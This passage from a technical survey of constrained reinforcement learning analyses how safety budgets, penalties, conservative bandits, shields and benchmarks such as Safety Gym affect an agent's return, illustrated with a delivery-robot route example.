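Eitan Altman's work is the standard reference on such problems. He showed that finite ones always have a best policy that is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and not on the time or past events, but this policy may have to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues say that several constraints may require randomising, but the two-route example shows that one constraint can be enough.

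The agent needs little randomness. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an agent with $K$ limits on long-run average costs never has to randomise in more than $K$ situations. The delivery robot has one limit and randomises once per trip, when it chooses a route. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a related result for problems with one constraint: some best strategy randomly mixes two fixed strategies, each of which is best at its own penalty. For the robot, always taking the fast route is best at any penalty below 15, and always taking the slow route is best at any penalty above 15.

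This causes trouble for training methods that adjust the penalty as they go. At any penalty other than 15, the robot learns to use one route all the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with an agent that moves between three places. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place, where it can never stay for two steps in a row. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability. If designers replace the requirements with rewards for visiting the regions, low rewards make the agent return to the third place too often, and a high reward for one region makes it stay in that region. When visits to all three places earn the same reward, every policy earns the same total, so training does not favor the best one.

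Adjusting the penalty for accidents can still produce the right average. Suppose that after each trip, the robot adds the number of accidents to the penalty and subtracts 0.05. A fast trip raises the penalty by 0.15 on average, and a slow one lowers it by 0.05. The penalty can stay near 15 only if the robot makes three slow trips for every fast one, which is the best mix. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps adjusting its penalty during use will meet its requirements in the long run. The gap between its expected return and the best possible is at most proportional to the size of the adjustments.

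They also warn that stopping such a process at an arbitrary moment won't reliably give a policy close to the best one. The same problem affects measurements of the gap from saved checkpoints. A checkpoint of the delivery robot would show either a gap of zero with four times the permitted accidents or a gap of 3 with none, but never the true gap of 2.25. The experimenter has to average over many checkpoints or let the penalty for accidents keep changing during the test.

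### How new skills change the permanent gap

The permanent gap is permanent only for given skills. The calculation took the earnings and accident rates of both routes as fixed, but a more capable robot might improve them. If the fast route earns $F$ with $a$ accidents and the slow one earns $S$ with none, the gap for a budget $d$ below $a$ is

$$J_U^* - J_G^* = (F - S)\left(1 - \frac{d}{a}\right)$$

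and the shadow price is $(F - S)/a$. With the budget still at 0.05, different improvements have very different effects:

| Improvement | Ungoverned | Governed | Permanent gap | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.75 | 2.25 | 15 |
| Accidents on the fast route fall to 0.1 | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Accidents on the fast route fall to 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast route earns 14 | 14 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 35 |
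| Slow route earns 9 | 10 | 9.25 | 0.75 | 5 |

The gap closes completely once the fast route is safe enough for the robot to use on every trip without exceeding the budget. Higher earnings on the fast route more than double the gap, even though the governed robot also earns more than before. If an improvement raised those earnings to 14 and also made the route safer, accidents would have to fall by about 63 percent, to 0.074 per trip, to keep the gap at 2.25. General progress in capability might therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether it does more to make risky behaviour more profitable or to make it safer.

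The shadow price is a poor guide to the size of the gap. If the accident rate on the fast route halves, the gap shrinks but the shadow price doubles, because the agent can now take twice as many fast trips for each permitted accident.

An improvement in skill can change either the permanent gap or the learning gap, depending on where the skill comes from. A better camera makes new policies possible, so it changes $J_G^*$. But if the robot could have learned to halve its accidents with its old camera and more practice, then careful driving was already among its possible policies. Its best return was 8.5, so the permanent gap was 1.5 and the other 0.75 was a learning gap. An experimenter who sees scores level off at 10 and 7.75 can't tell these cases apart without training for longer or trying another method.

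### Average budgets and limits on every trip

An average budget reduces return less than the other usual constraints, but it gives weak protection on any particular occasion. The robot takes a route with a 20 percent chance of an accident on a quarter of its trips. Assuming at most one accident per trip, the expected number over 100 trips is five, exactly the budgeted number, but the chance of more than five is about 38 percent.

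An average can also hide differences between robots. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, describes a way to compute the best mixed policies, in which an agent picks one fixed rule at random at the start and keeps it. In a fleet of 100 delivery robots using such a policy, about 25 would always take the fast route and 75 the slow one. The fleet would meet its accident budget, but those 25 robots would have accidents at four times the permitted rate for as long as they operated.

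Many formulations also discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an accident 100 steps from now counts for 37 percent of an immediate one, so a policy can meet a discounted budget by delaying its accidents. Kushwaha and colleagues describe alternatives such as limiting the average cost in the worst few percent of cases. These protect better against rare disasters, but they usually don't fit the linear programme, so the best policy is harder to find.

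The town could instead require that no single trip carry more than a 0.05 chance of an accident. The limit is the same as before, but this rule excludes the fast route completely, so the robot earns 7 and the gap is 3.

Better driving also affects the gap differently under the two rules. As the accident rate on the fast route falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05, the gap under the average budget shrinks from 2.25 to 1.5 and then to zero. Under the limit on every trip, the gap stays at 3 until the rate reaches 0.05, then drops to zero. An experimenter who measured the gap only before this drop might conclude that it would never close, and no curve fitted to those measurements would predict the drop.

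An agent that must never have an accident has to look ahead. A robot that is going too fast to stop before a wall has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term viability kernel for the set of situations from which an agent can still avoid failure forever. An agent that must never fail has to stay inside this set, so it must give up some actions that do no immediate harm. The gap also includes the return it would have earned from those actions.

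An agent is also harder to train when it must obey a limit at every step. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods typically either need prior knowledge of what is safe or satisfy the constraint only on average. Their own method learns an estimate of how safe the current policy is and uses it to cap the value the agent assigns to future reward. In theory, the agent ends up with a policy that collects as much reward as possible while staying safe at all times. Their convergence analysis covers problems with finitely many situations and actions. In tests with neural networks on simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no violations, which is weaker than the theoretical guarantee.

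### When a penalty gives the same result as a constraint

Designers often use a fixed penalty for each accident instead of a budget. With a penalty of 14, the fast route is worth $10 - 0.2 \times 14 = 7.2$ to the robot, so it always takes that route and causes four times the permitted accidents. With a penalty of 16, the fast route is worth 6.8 and the robot never takes it. The robot then earns 7, which is 0.75 less than it could earn under the budget. With a penalty of exactly 15, the routes are worth the same, so the robot has no reason to choose the right mix over any other.

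Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that penalties and budgets trace the same set of trade-offs between return and cost. This is correct, but sweeping the penalty in the example would produce only the two ends of that set, and everything between them ties at 15. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the same four authors, state this limitation explicitly in their 2021 paper. A designer who wants a particular accident rate between the two ends therefore needs a budget.

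Penalties work much better when the budget is zero. Massiani and colleagues proved that, in this case, any penalty above a finite threshold leads to the best policy among those that never fail. The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and that failure, once unavoidable, happens within a fixed time.

An agent that leaves the viability kernel is certain to fail before long, so it will incur the penalty, and discounting can reduce that penalty only by a limited amount. Rewards are bounded, so a large enough penalty outweighs anything the agent could collect before failing, which makes staying inside always better. An agent that stays inside never incurs the penalty, so raising it further doesn't change which of the safe policies is best.

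The threshold can be high when failure takes a long time. In one of their examples, a robot falling off a shelf earns reward during the fall and is penalised only when it hits the ground. With their settings and a discount that reduces rewards to 37 percent of their value with each unit of time, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit, 39 for three units and 295 for five. They conclude that designers should penalise the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, which in this example is when the robot leaves the shelf.

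A badly designed reward also raises the threshold. In a simplified satellite simulation, Massiani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near its target position, even if it was moving too fast to stay within its permitted range. They needed a penalty of 111 to make the best policy stay safe whenever safety was still possible.

A zero budget is only useful if the agent can do its work without any risk. Suppose the slow route also causes 0.01 accidents per trip, and the robot may stay in its depot, where it earns nothing and causes no accidents. Penalties between about 16 and 700 make it take the slow route, and anything above 700 keeps it in the depot. Staying there is the best policy with no accidents, but it widens the gap to the full 10. If even the depot carries some risk, no policy satisfies a zero budget. Massiani and colleagues expect large penalties to reduce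 performance in such cases and recommend a limit on risk instead.

Penalties also complicate measuring the gap, so task scores should leave them out. At a penalty of 15, the governed robot's best mix scores 7.75 on the task, but its penalised reward is only 7 because the penalty for its 0.05 accidents subtracts 0.75. Comparing that 7 with the ungoverned robot's 10 would give a gap of 3 instead of 2.25.

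Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is always enough for agents that use neural networks. Their proof treats the values of safe and unsafe situations as independent, but a network stores them in the same parameters, so a huge penalty for one situation can distort the network's estimates for others. Very large penalties can also discourage exploration, which adds to the part of the gap that comes from slower learning.

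## The part of the gap that comes from slower learning

In the two-route example, the robot knew the accident rate of each route. A real robot has to learn these rates by driving, and a safety constraint slows this down. The robot can't try an action until it has reason to think the action is safe, so at first it has fewer options and learns little about the others. It also has to gather evidence about harm, which is often rare. A few trips may be enough to see that one route earns more reward than another. But to show with 95 percent confidence that a route causes fewer than 0.05 accidents per trip, the robot needs 59 trips in a row without an accident. For a limit of one accident in ten thousand trips, it needs about 30,000.

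Theorists measure such losses as regret, the total return an agent loses during learning compared with always following the best policy its own rules permit. The governed agent's regret minus the ungoverned agent's is the learning gap summed over all rounds.

### Conservative bandits

The simplest models of this problem are bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) described a company that wants to test new versions of its website but must never fall more than 10 percent below its usual revenue. The current website is the default action and has a known average reward of $\mu_0$ per round. There are $K$ alternatives. After every round $t$, the learner's total expected reward must be at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$, where $\alpha$ is the share it may lose, here 0.1.

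This constraint sets a minimum for earnings rather than a limit on accidents. The best action always satisfies it, so the permanent gap is zero, and any lasting difference between the learners' totals comes from the learning gap.

The learner may experiment only when its past surplus can pay for the risk. The surplus after $t$ rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the action chosen in round $s$. In each round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, computes a confidence interval for every alternative and finds the action whose interval reaches highest. An ordinary UCB (upper confidence bound) learner would simply take that action. Conservative UCB first calculates what the surplus would be if every alternative it has tried, and the one it is about to try, were only as good as the bottom of its interval.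 If the result is at least zero, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default, which adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the surplus.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the floor is 0.45, so each default round adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untried alternative might earn nothing, so one trial could reduce the surplus by 0.45. The learner therefore has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. As it learns more about an alternative, the bottom of the interval rises, and the algorithm revalues all earlier trials at the new figure. Once the bottom is above 0.45, further trials of that alternative add to the surplus.

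Wu and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer can choose, the algorithm respects the floor in every round and its regret after $n$ rounds is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

The factor $L$ grows roughly like a logarithm of $n$ or more slowly. The first term is the usual regret of a UCB learner, and the second is the extra regret due to the floor. Halving the permitted loss $\alpha$ doubles the extra regret. The bound has the same order if the learner must also estimate the default's reward.

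A cruder method is to play the default until the surplus covers everything UCB might lose, then run UCB without restrictions. This multiplies the guaranteed regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example, instead of adding a separate term. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case. Any learner that respects the floor will face some problem on which its regret is at least proportional to the larger of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ and $\sqrt{Kn}$. Only the second grows with $n$, so the floor matters less in longer runs. If an adversary can set the rewards, their bound on the extra regret is higher and contains $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, or 400 in the example, though they could not say whether a better algorithm would avoid this.

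In Wu and colleagues' bound, the extra regret still grows slowly with the length of the run. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) removed this growth for problems in which each action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so trying one advertisement, for example, also gives information about others. Kazerouni and colleagues proved that the learner needs the default in only a limited number of rounds, however long it runs.

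For example, suppose that after $m$ experimental rounds, the learner has earned at most $2\sqrt{m}$ less than the default would have, while the floor permits a shortfall of $0.05m$ for those rounds. The difference, $2\sqrt{m} - 0.05m$, peaks at 20 after 400 experimental rounds and falls to zero after 1,600. Each default round adds 0.05 to the permitted shortfall, so 400 default rounds are enough to cover the peak. If the default earns 0.1 less per round than the best action, the total extra loss never exceeds 40, however long the learner runs.

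Kazerouni and colleagues simulated learners choosing among 100 actions, where the default was the tenth best, for 40,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. At first the conservative learner lost much less per round because the unrestricted one tried some very poor actions, so the learning gap was negative. The conservative learner's average regret later converged to the unrestricted learner's, and converged faster when the floor was looser. During the first 1,000 rounds, the unrestricted learner was often below the floor, while the conservative learner never was.

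Later work found the same kind of fixed extra loss in performance in more complicated problems. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) covers learners that choose several items at a time, and *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) covers learners that know only the probabilities of the circumstances they face.

The guarantee is harder to extend to agents whose actions have delayed effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that switching back to the default policy may not raise the surplus immediately. For example, a delivery robot that abandons an experiment on a distant street gets no reward until it has driven back. The guarantee also covers only expected reward, so bad luck can still push the actual reward below the floor. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, whose own theory appears below, wrote in 2020 that conservative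 algorithms perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

### Three ways the average loss can develop

A fixed extra loss becomes negligible if the agent runs for long enough, but other losses fade slowly or not at all. This table gives the average extra loss per round in three invented cases, with the figures chosen so that all three are equal after 1,000 rounds:

| Rounds | Total stays at 500 | Total grows as $T^{2/3}$ | Best action out of reach |
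|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If the agent loses a fixed total of 500, all in the first 100 rounds, its loss is the largest of the three cases for a developer who stops after those rounds and by far the smallest for one who continues to a million. If the total grows as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, a thousandfold increase in training reduces the average loss per round only tenfold, while the total rises from 500 to 50,000. If the agent can never reach its best permitted action, more training does not reduce the average.

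These averages include all earlier rounds, whereas a test of a saved checkpoint measures only the current loss. An agent with a fixed total loss may have no learning gap left after 10,000 rounds, while its average loss is still 0.05. In the formula $g + a\,t^{-b}$ from the discussion of measurement, if total loss grows as $T^{2/3}$, the gap fades with $b = 1/3$. An unreachable action adds to $g$.

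### When every action has to be safe

A floor on total earnings lets a learner build up a surplus before trying a risky experiment. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a stricter rule, under which each action has to stay within a limit. One of its examples is managing electricity demand without ever exceeding what the grid can carry.

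In Amani and colleagues' model, reward and safety depend on the same unknown weights, so the algorithm also learns about the safety limit from the rewards of safe actions. It begins with random actions from a small set that is safe whatever the weights are. It then estimates the weights, keeps only the actions that are safe for every plausible value, and picks the most promising of these. The remaining actions may not include the best safe one, and Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the regret of safety.

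If the best safe action lies strictly inside the limit by a known margin, a short period of random exploration is enough to identify it as safe. That period grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, $T$, and total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, as it would without the limit. The margin still matters in short runs, because halving it makes the necessary exploration about four times as long.

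If the best safe action lies exactly on the limit, their bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. Leaving out constants, $T'$ rounds of random exploration lose about $T'$ in total. They also leave an error of about $1/\sqrt{T'}$ in the estimated position of the limit, so the learner loses about that much in every later round. In a run of a million rounds, the total loss is about 33,000 with 1,000 random rounds, 20,000 with 10,000, and 103,000 with 100,000. With 10,000 random rounds, the random phase and the later rounds each lose about 10,000. The best length for the random phase and the resulting total loss both grow as $T^{2/3}$.

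The slower rate applies whenever the limit causes a permanent gap. In this model, the available actions form a continuous range, and reward changes linearly across it. If the best safe action were strictly inside the limit, no action beyond the limit would be better, so there would be no permanent gap. When there is one, the best safe action is therefore on the limit, where learning is hardest.

But $T^{2/3}$ is an upper bound for one algorithm, and Amani and colleagues left open whether another could do better. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified algorithm whose regret in the same setting grows as $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Ignoring logarithms, the average loss falls about 32-fold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, instead of tenfold, so the slow rate seems to have come from the earlier algorithm rather than the constraint.

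### Safe options that stay out of reach

Amani and colleagues' learner can map the whole safe set because it starts with small actions that are safe in every direction, and because a small action gives information about larger ones in the same direction. Many real problems have neither property.

Suppose a third route earns 9 per trip and causes no accidents, but the robot may not use any route until it has shown that the route is safe. Its trips on the slow route provide no evidence about the third one, so it keeps earning 7 per trip instead of 9, however long it trains. This loss of 2 per trip belongs to the learning gap because the rule permits the third route once there is evidence that it is safe. Better training methods alone won't recover the loss, but evidence from a simulator, an inspection by a person or records from other vehicles could.

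An average budget avoids this trap by letting the robot take some risk to gather evidence. If the budget is 0.05 accidents per trip and a trip can have at most one accident, the robot can take the new route once for every 19 accident-free trips on the slow route, even if the trip on the new route were certain to end in an accident. At this pace, it would need 1,180 trips in total to complete the 59 trips needed to show that the new route meets the limit. The robot could take the new route more often as safe trips made a high accident rate less plausible. But if the new route were dangerous, people might get hurt while the robot gathered the evidence.

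Designers can also allow some losses at the start. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a fixed reserve to the learner's surplus. In the website example, a reserve of 4.5 would allow ten trials of unknown alternatives without any default rounds first. Past data improve the learner's estimates but do not add to the reserve. A larger reserve lets the learner take more risk without making its estimates more certain.

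### Allowing violations during learning

Agents in a constrained Markov decision process face a harder problem than bandits because their actions affect which situations they meet later. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analyzed four algorithms that can exceed their constraint budgets while they learn. They proved that the lost return and the total harm above the budget both grow at most as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a robot had exactly $\sqrt{K}$ accidents too many, it would exceed its budget by 100 accidents in 10,000 trips and by 1,000 in a million. The total excess would grow even as the excess per trip fell from 0.01 to 0.001.

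An agent that breaks its constraint can have negative regret. If the delivery robot spends its first 100 trips on the fast route, it earns 225 more than the best permitted policy would, but it also causes 20 accidents on average instead of the permitted five. A small learning gap is therefore a good sign only if the agent kept to its budget during training.

Caution in some episodes can also offset violations in others. Efroni and colleagues avoid this for two algorithms that plan with optimistic estimates by counting only the episodes that exceed the budget. For their two algorithms that adjust a penalty, they could bound only the net total of violations. An agent could satisfy that bound by alternating between no accidents and twice the permitted number. Many practical methods also adjust a penalty, so the weaker guarantee is more relevant to them.

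### How much data a strict constraint requires

Theorists also study sample complexity, the number of observations an agent needs to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated it for an agent with a simulator that can show the result of any action in any situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

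| Requirement for the final policy | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| No constraint | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Does not exceed the budget | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

Here $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the difference between the budget and the total cost of the safest policy. Up to the omitted factors, learning under a constraint that allows small violations takes no more data than learning without a constraint. For the strict version, which allows no violations, Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra data on the hardest problems.

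The strict requirement multiplies the number of observations by $1/[(1-\gamma)\zeta]^2$. The quantity in brackets is how far the safest policy stays below the limit, as a share of the largest possible total cost. The slow route stays 0.05 accidents per trip below the robot's budget, and the worst policy has one accident per trip, so the robot would need about 400 times as much data in the worst case. If the town cut the budget to 0.01, the factor would be 10,000.

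The shadow price helps explain the extra data. A robot that must not exceed 0.05 accidents per trip has to aim lower to allow for errors in its estimates. If it aims for 0.04, it gives up 0.15 per trip at the shadow price of 15 per accident. To halve that loss, it has to halve its margin. It must then estimate the accident rate twice as precisely, which takes about four times as much data.

If small violations are acceptable, the robot does not need this margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) applies this to agents whose score is a long-run average. Its algorithm loosens the constraint by a quarter of the permitted error before looking for a policy, and any violations caused by errors in its estimates stay within the allowed amount.

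An agent can crash any number of times in a simulator, so collecting these observations there takes only computing time. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) found the same pattern for agents that learn by acting in the environment. For episodes of $H$ steps, the agent needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ observations if small violations are acceptable, which matches the known minimum for learning without constraints. With a strict constraint, the bound is $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. Developers who claim that a constraint barely slows learning should therefore state whether the final policy may exceed its budget, and by how much.

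### How a shield can speed up learning

The agents discussed so far had to discover for themselves what is safe. A shield is built with information about what is safe, and it removes unsafe options while the agent trains.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate a shield automatically. Designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and supply a simplified model of the environment. A program then finds the situations from which the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever the environment does. During training, the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those situations. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, while others check the action it chooses and replace it if it is unsafe.

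If a crowd can form in one minute and the delivery robot needs two minutes to cross a square, the shield may have to keep the robot out even when the square is empty. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, so a shield designed for crowds that form slowly will let the robot get caught in one that forms quickly. A shield needs no information about how the agent learns, so designers can use the same one with different training methods.

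Removing dangerous actions can speed up learning because an agent that crashes early never sees what comes later. Suppose a trip has ten junctions with four options each, and one option at every junction causes a crash that ends the trip. An untrained robot that chooses at random completes $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6 percent, of its trips. With a shield that removes the dangerous options, it completes every trip, so it receives the reward for a delivery about 18 times as often. It also has fewer actions to compare. Halving the number of alternatives lowers the bandit regret bound $\sqrt{nKL}$ by about 29 percent.

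In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, agents with shields performed at least as well as those without, and in most cases they learned better. The learning gap was therefore negative in these experiments. The shielded agents' advantage shrinks once the unshielded agents have also learned to avoid crashes.

In these cases, avoiding danger also helped with the task. In the two-route example, if a shield always blocks the fast route, the robot doesn't have to compare routes, so it does as well as the shield allows from the first trip. But the permanent gap of 3 per trip remains. Similarly, an overly cautious model widens the permanent gap by making the shield block safe actions too.

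According to the paper, the main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The paper argues that this work is worthwhile where learning has to be safe.

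## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents trained with and without constraints

Theoretical results give upper bounds on how much performance an agent can lose by learning under a constraint, but mostly for small or highly simplified problems. For agents that use neural networks, researchers have to train agents with and without the constraint and compare them, usually on simulated robots.

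### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which a robot must do a job while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe its 18 constrained tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each combination of robot and job has two levels, with more hazards in the second. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a route.

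Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues set the constraint budget at a cost of 25 per episode. They trained the point and car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per task.

The ungoverned robots learned with PPO or TRPO, two common algorithms that keep each change to the policy small. Two of the governed versions added a penalty for unsafe contact, whose weight rises when the robot exceeds its budget. The third used CPO (constrained policy optimization), which works out a new penalty at every update. This table gives the averages over all 18 tasks, as percentages of PPO's figures:

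| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above budget | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| PPO with penalty | 24.0 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO with penalty | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |

TRPO with a penalty kept about 30 percent of plain TRPO's return. CPO lost much less return, but its robots exceeded the budget by more than half as much as PPO's did, so its small loss does not show that agents can stay within the budget and still perform nearly as well. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds its budget below every agent that keeps to it.

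The budget was 25 at both levels, but hazards are denser at level 2, so it was harder to meet there. TRPO with a penalty earned about 45 percent of plain TRPO's return at level 1 and only 14 percent at level 2.

The loss of return also varied widely by robot. Under the penalty, TRPO kept 39 percent of its return with the point robot, 32 percent with the car and 8 percent with Doggo. With PPO, the constrained Doggo earned nothing. Unconstrained Doggos learned to walk, and constrained point robots learned to do the same tasks within the budget. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. This is probably because a robot learning to walk stumbles into hazards and collects penalties long before it earns much reward, so it scores better by standing still. If so, much of Doggo's lost return comes from difficulty in learning, which persisted even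 with ten times as much training as the other robots received.

The average cost during training shows harm that the final scores leave out. TRPO with a penalty ended close to its budget, but over all of training it caused about a quarter as much unsafe contact per step as PPO. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Even a robot that used exactly its budget in every episode would make 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

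### Which gaps look permanent

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym. It added two robots, a task in which the robot circles between walls it must not cross, and six tasks in which a simulated body such as an ant or a humanoid runs under a speed limit. It kept the budget of 25 and compared PPO with eight constrained algorithms. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark that builds on Safety Gym.

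Their results make it possible to pick, for each robot and task, the highest return among the constrained algorithms that stayed within the budget. As a percentage of PPO's return, it varied as follows on the speed-limit tasks and the easier level of the others:

| Task | Number of robots | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run under a speed limit | 6 | 48 | 91 |
| Circle between walls | 5 | 60 | 86 |
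| Reach goals | 5 | 29 | 119 |
| Push a box | 5 | 33 | 530 |
| Press buttons | 5 | none within budget | 10 |

Picking the best of eight algorithms after the fact favours the governed agents, because some of the winners were lucky. The 530 percent figure is also misleading, because the ungoverned robot, trained with PPO, scored only 0.82 on that task and so had hardly learned to push the box. The governed robot scored 4.35.

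The speed-limit tasks give the clearest sign of a permanent gap. The robots earn more reward by moving faster, which the rule restricts. On the ant, seven of the eight constrained algorithms kept between 51 and 55 percent of PPO's return, all within the budget. This agreement suggests that they are near the best return the rule allows, since their returns would probably have varied more if they had stopped at different distances from it, but the algorithms may instead share a weakness. If the constrained ants are near that limit, more training can only widen the gap, by making the unconstrained ant faster.

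Averaged over the six speed-limit tasks, PPO with a penalty had 98 percent less cost (the measure of constraint violations) than plain PPO and 45 percent less return. The size of the loss in return depends on how well the unconstrained agent performs. In one task, where several agents jointly control a humanoid under a speed limit, the constrained agents earned a return of 527. Without the constraint, MAPPO earned 975, which is 448 more, and HAPPO earned 2,718, which is 2,191 more. The constrained agents used a version of MAPPO, and a constrained version of HAPPO might have done better.

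The results varied much more on the task of steering the point robot to goals. Four constrained algorithms stayed within the budget and kept 46, 53, 71 and 72 percent of PPO's return. All four had the same task and budget, and therefore the same permanent gap. Apart from chance, the difference of 26 percentage points between the worst and the best must be due to slower or poorer learning.

The quality of the code can affect performance more than the choice of algorithm. On the single-agent humanoid task, Ji and colleagues ran different implementations of TRPO with a penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code achieved 5 percent of PPO's return and another library's code achieved 71 percent, both within the budget. A developer who tried only the 2019 code might conclude that the speed limit made the task almost impossible. The implementations differed less on the goal tasks.

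One constrained racing car earned more reward than the unconstrained one, 13.4 against 11.3, with less than a fifth of the safety cost. But the constrained car was trained with TRPO and a penalty, while the unconstrained one was trained with PPO. In Safety Gym, TRPO without a penalty earned 44 percent more reward than PPO on the point robot's tasks, so the constrained car's higher reward may come from the algorithm rather than the constraint.

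Ji and colleagues found that the cost of PPO with a penalty swings above and below the budget during training, so final scores also depend on when training stops. A variant called CPPO-PID reduces these swings by basing the penalty on the current excess over the budget, the accumulated past excess and how fast the cost is changing. It spent less time far above the budget than PPO with an ordinary penalty, with similar returns.

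### Better algorithms and other budgets

If part of the gap comes from poor learning, a better algorithm should reduce it. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five tasks with point and car robots. Their algorithm, CVPO, first calculates improved action probabilities for a sample of past situations:

$$q(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

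Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the current probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost the agent expects from then on. $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost, and a larger $\eta$ keeps the new probabilities closer to the old ones. CVPO calculates $\lambda$ and $\eta$ from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the penalty a little at a time. It then trains the network to imitate the improved probabilities.

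Liu and colleagues report that CVPO performed about as well as TRPO trained without the constraint, while still satisfying the constraint. It reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations during training than the constrained on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience.

The result shows that a constrained agent with a newer algorithm can match an unconstrained agent with an older one, but the constraint may still have reduced performance. CVPO reuses stored experience, which makes it much more efficient than TRPO, an algorithm from 2015, though it takes more computation per update. A fairer comparison would use CVPO without its constraint as the baseline, and that agent might have scored higher than both of the others.

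Measuring how the loss depends on strictness requires varying the budget. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained agents that receive the budget as an input, so one agent can work under many budgets. The agents collected their training data under budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and the researchers tested them at budgets from 10 to 70. The five tasks used simulated balls, cars, drones and ants. The researchers say that stricter constraints typically lower the reward, and they found that their agent's performance changed smoothly with the budget.

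They also tried a less demanding method, which trains a separate agent for each of the three budgets and blends the two nearest policies to serve a budget in between. For a drone flying between two boundaries, the average returns were nearly the same, at 462 for the blended policies and 459 for the agent that took the budget as an input. But the blended policies exceeded their budgets by 48 on average, compared with 0.2 for the other agent. Training at six budgets instead of three lowered the blended policies' excess only to 30.

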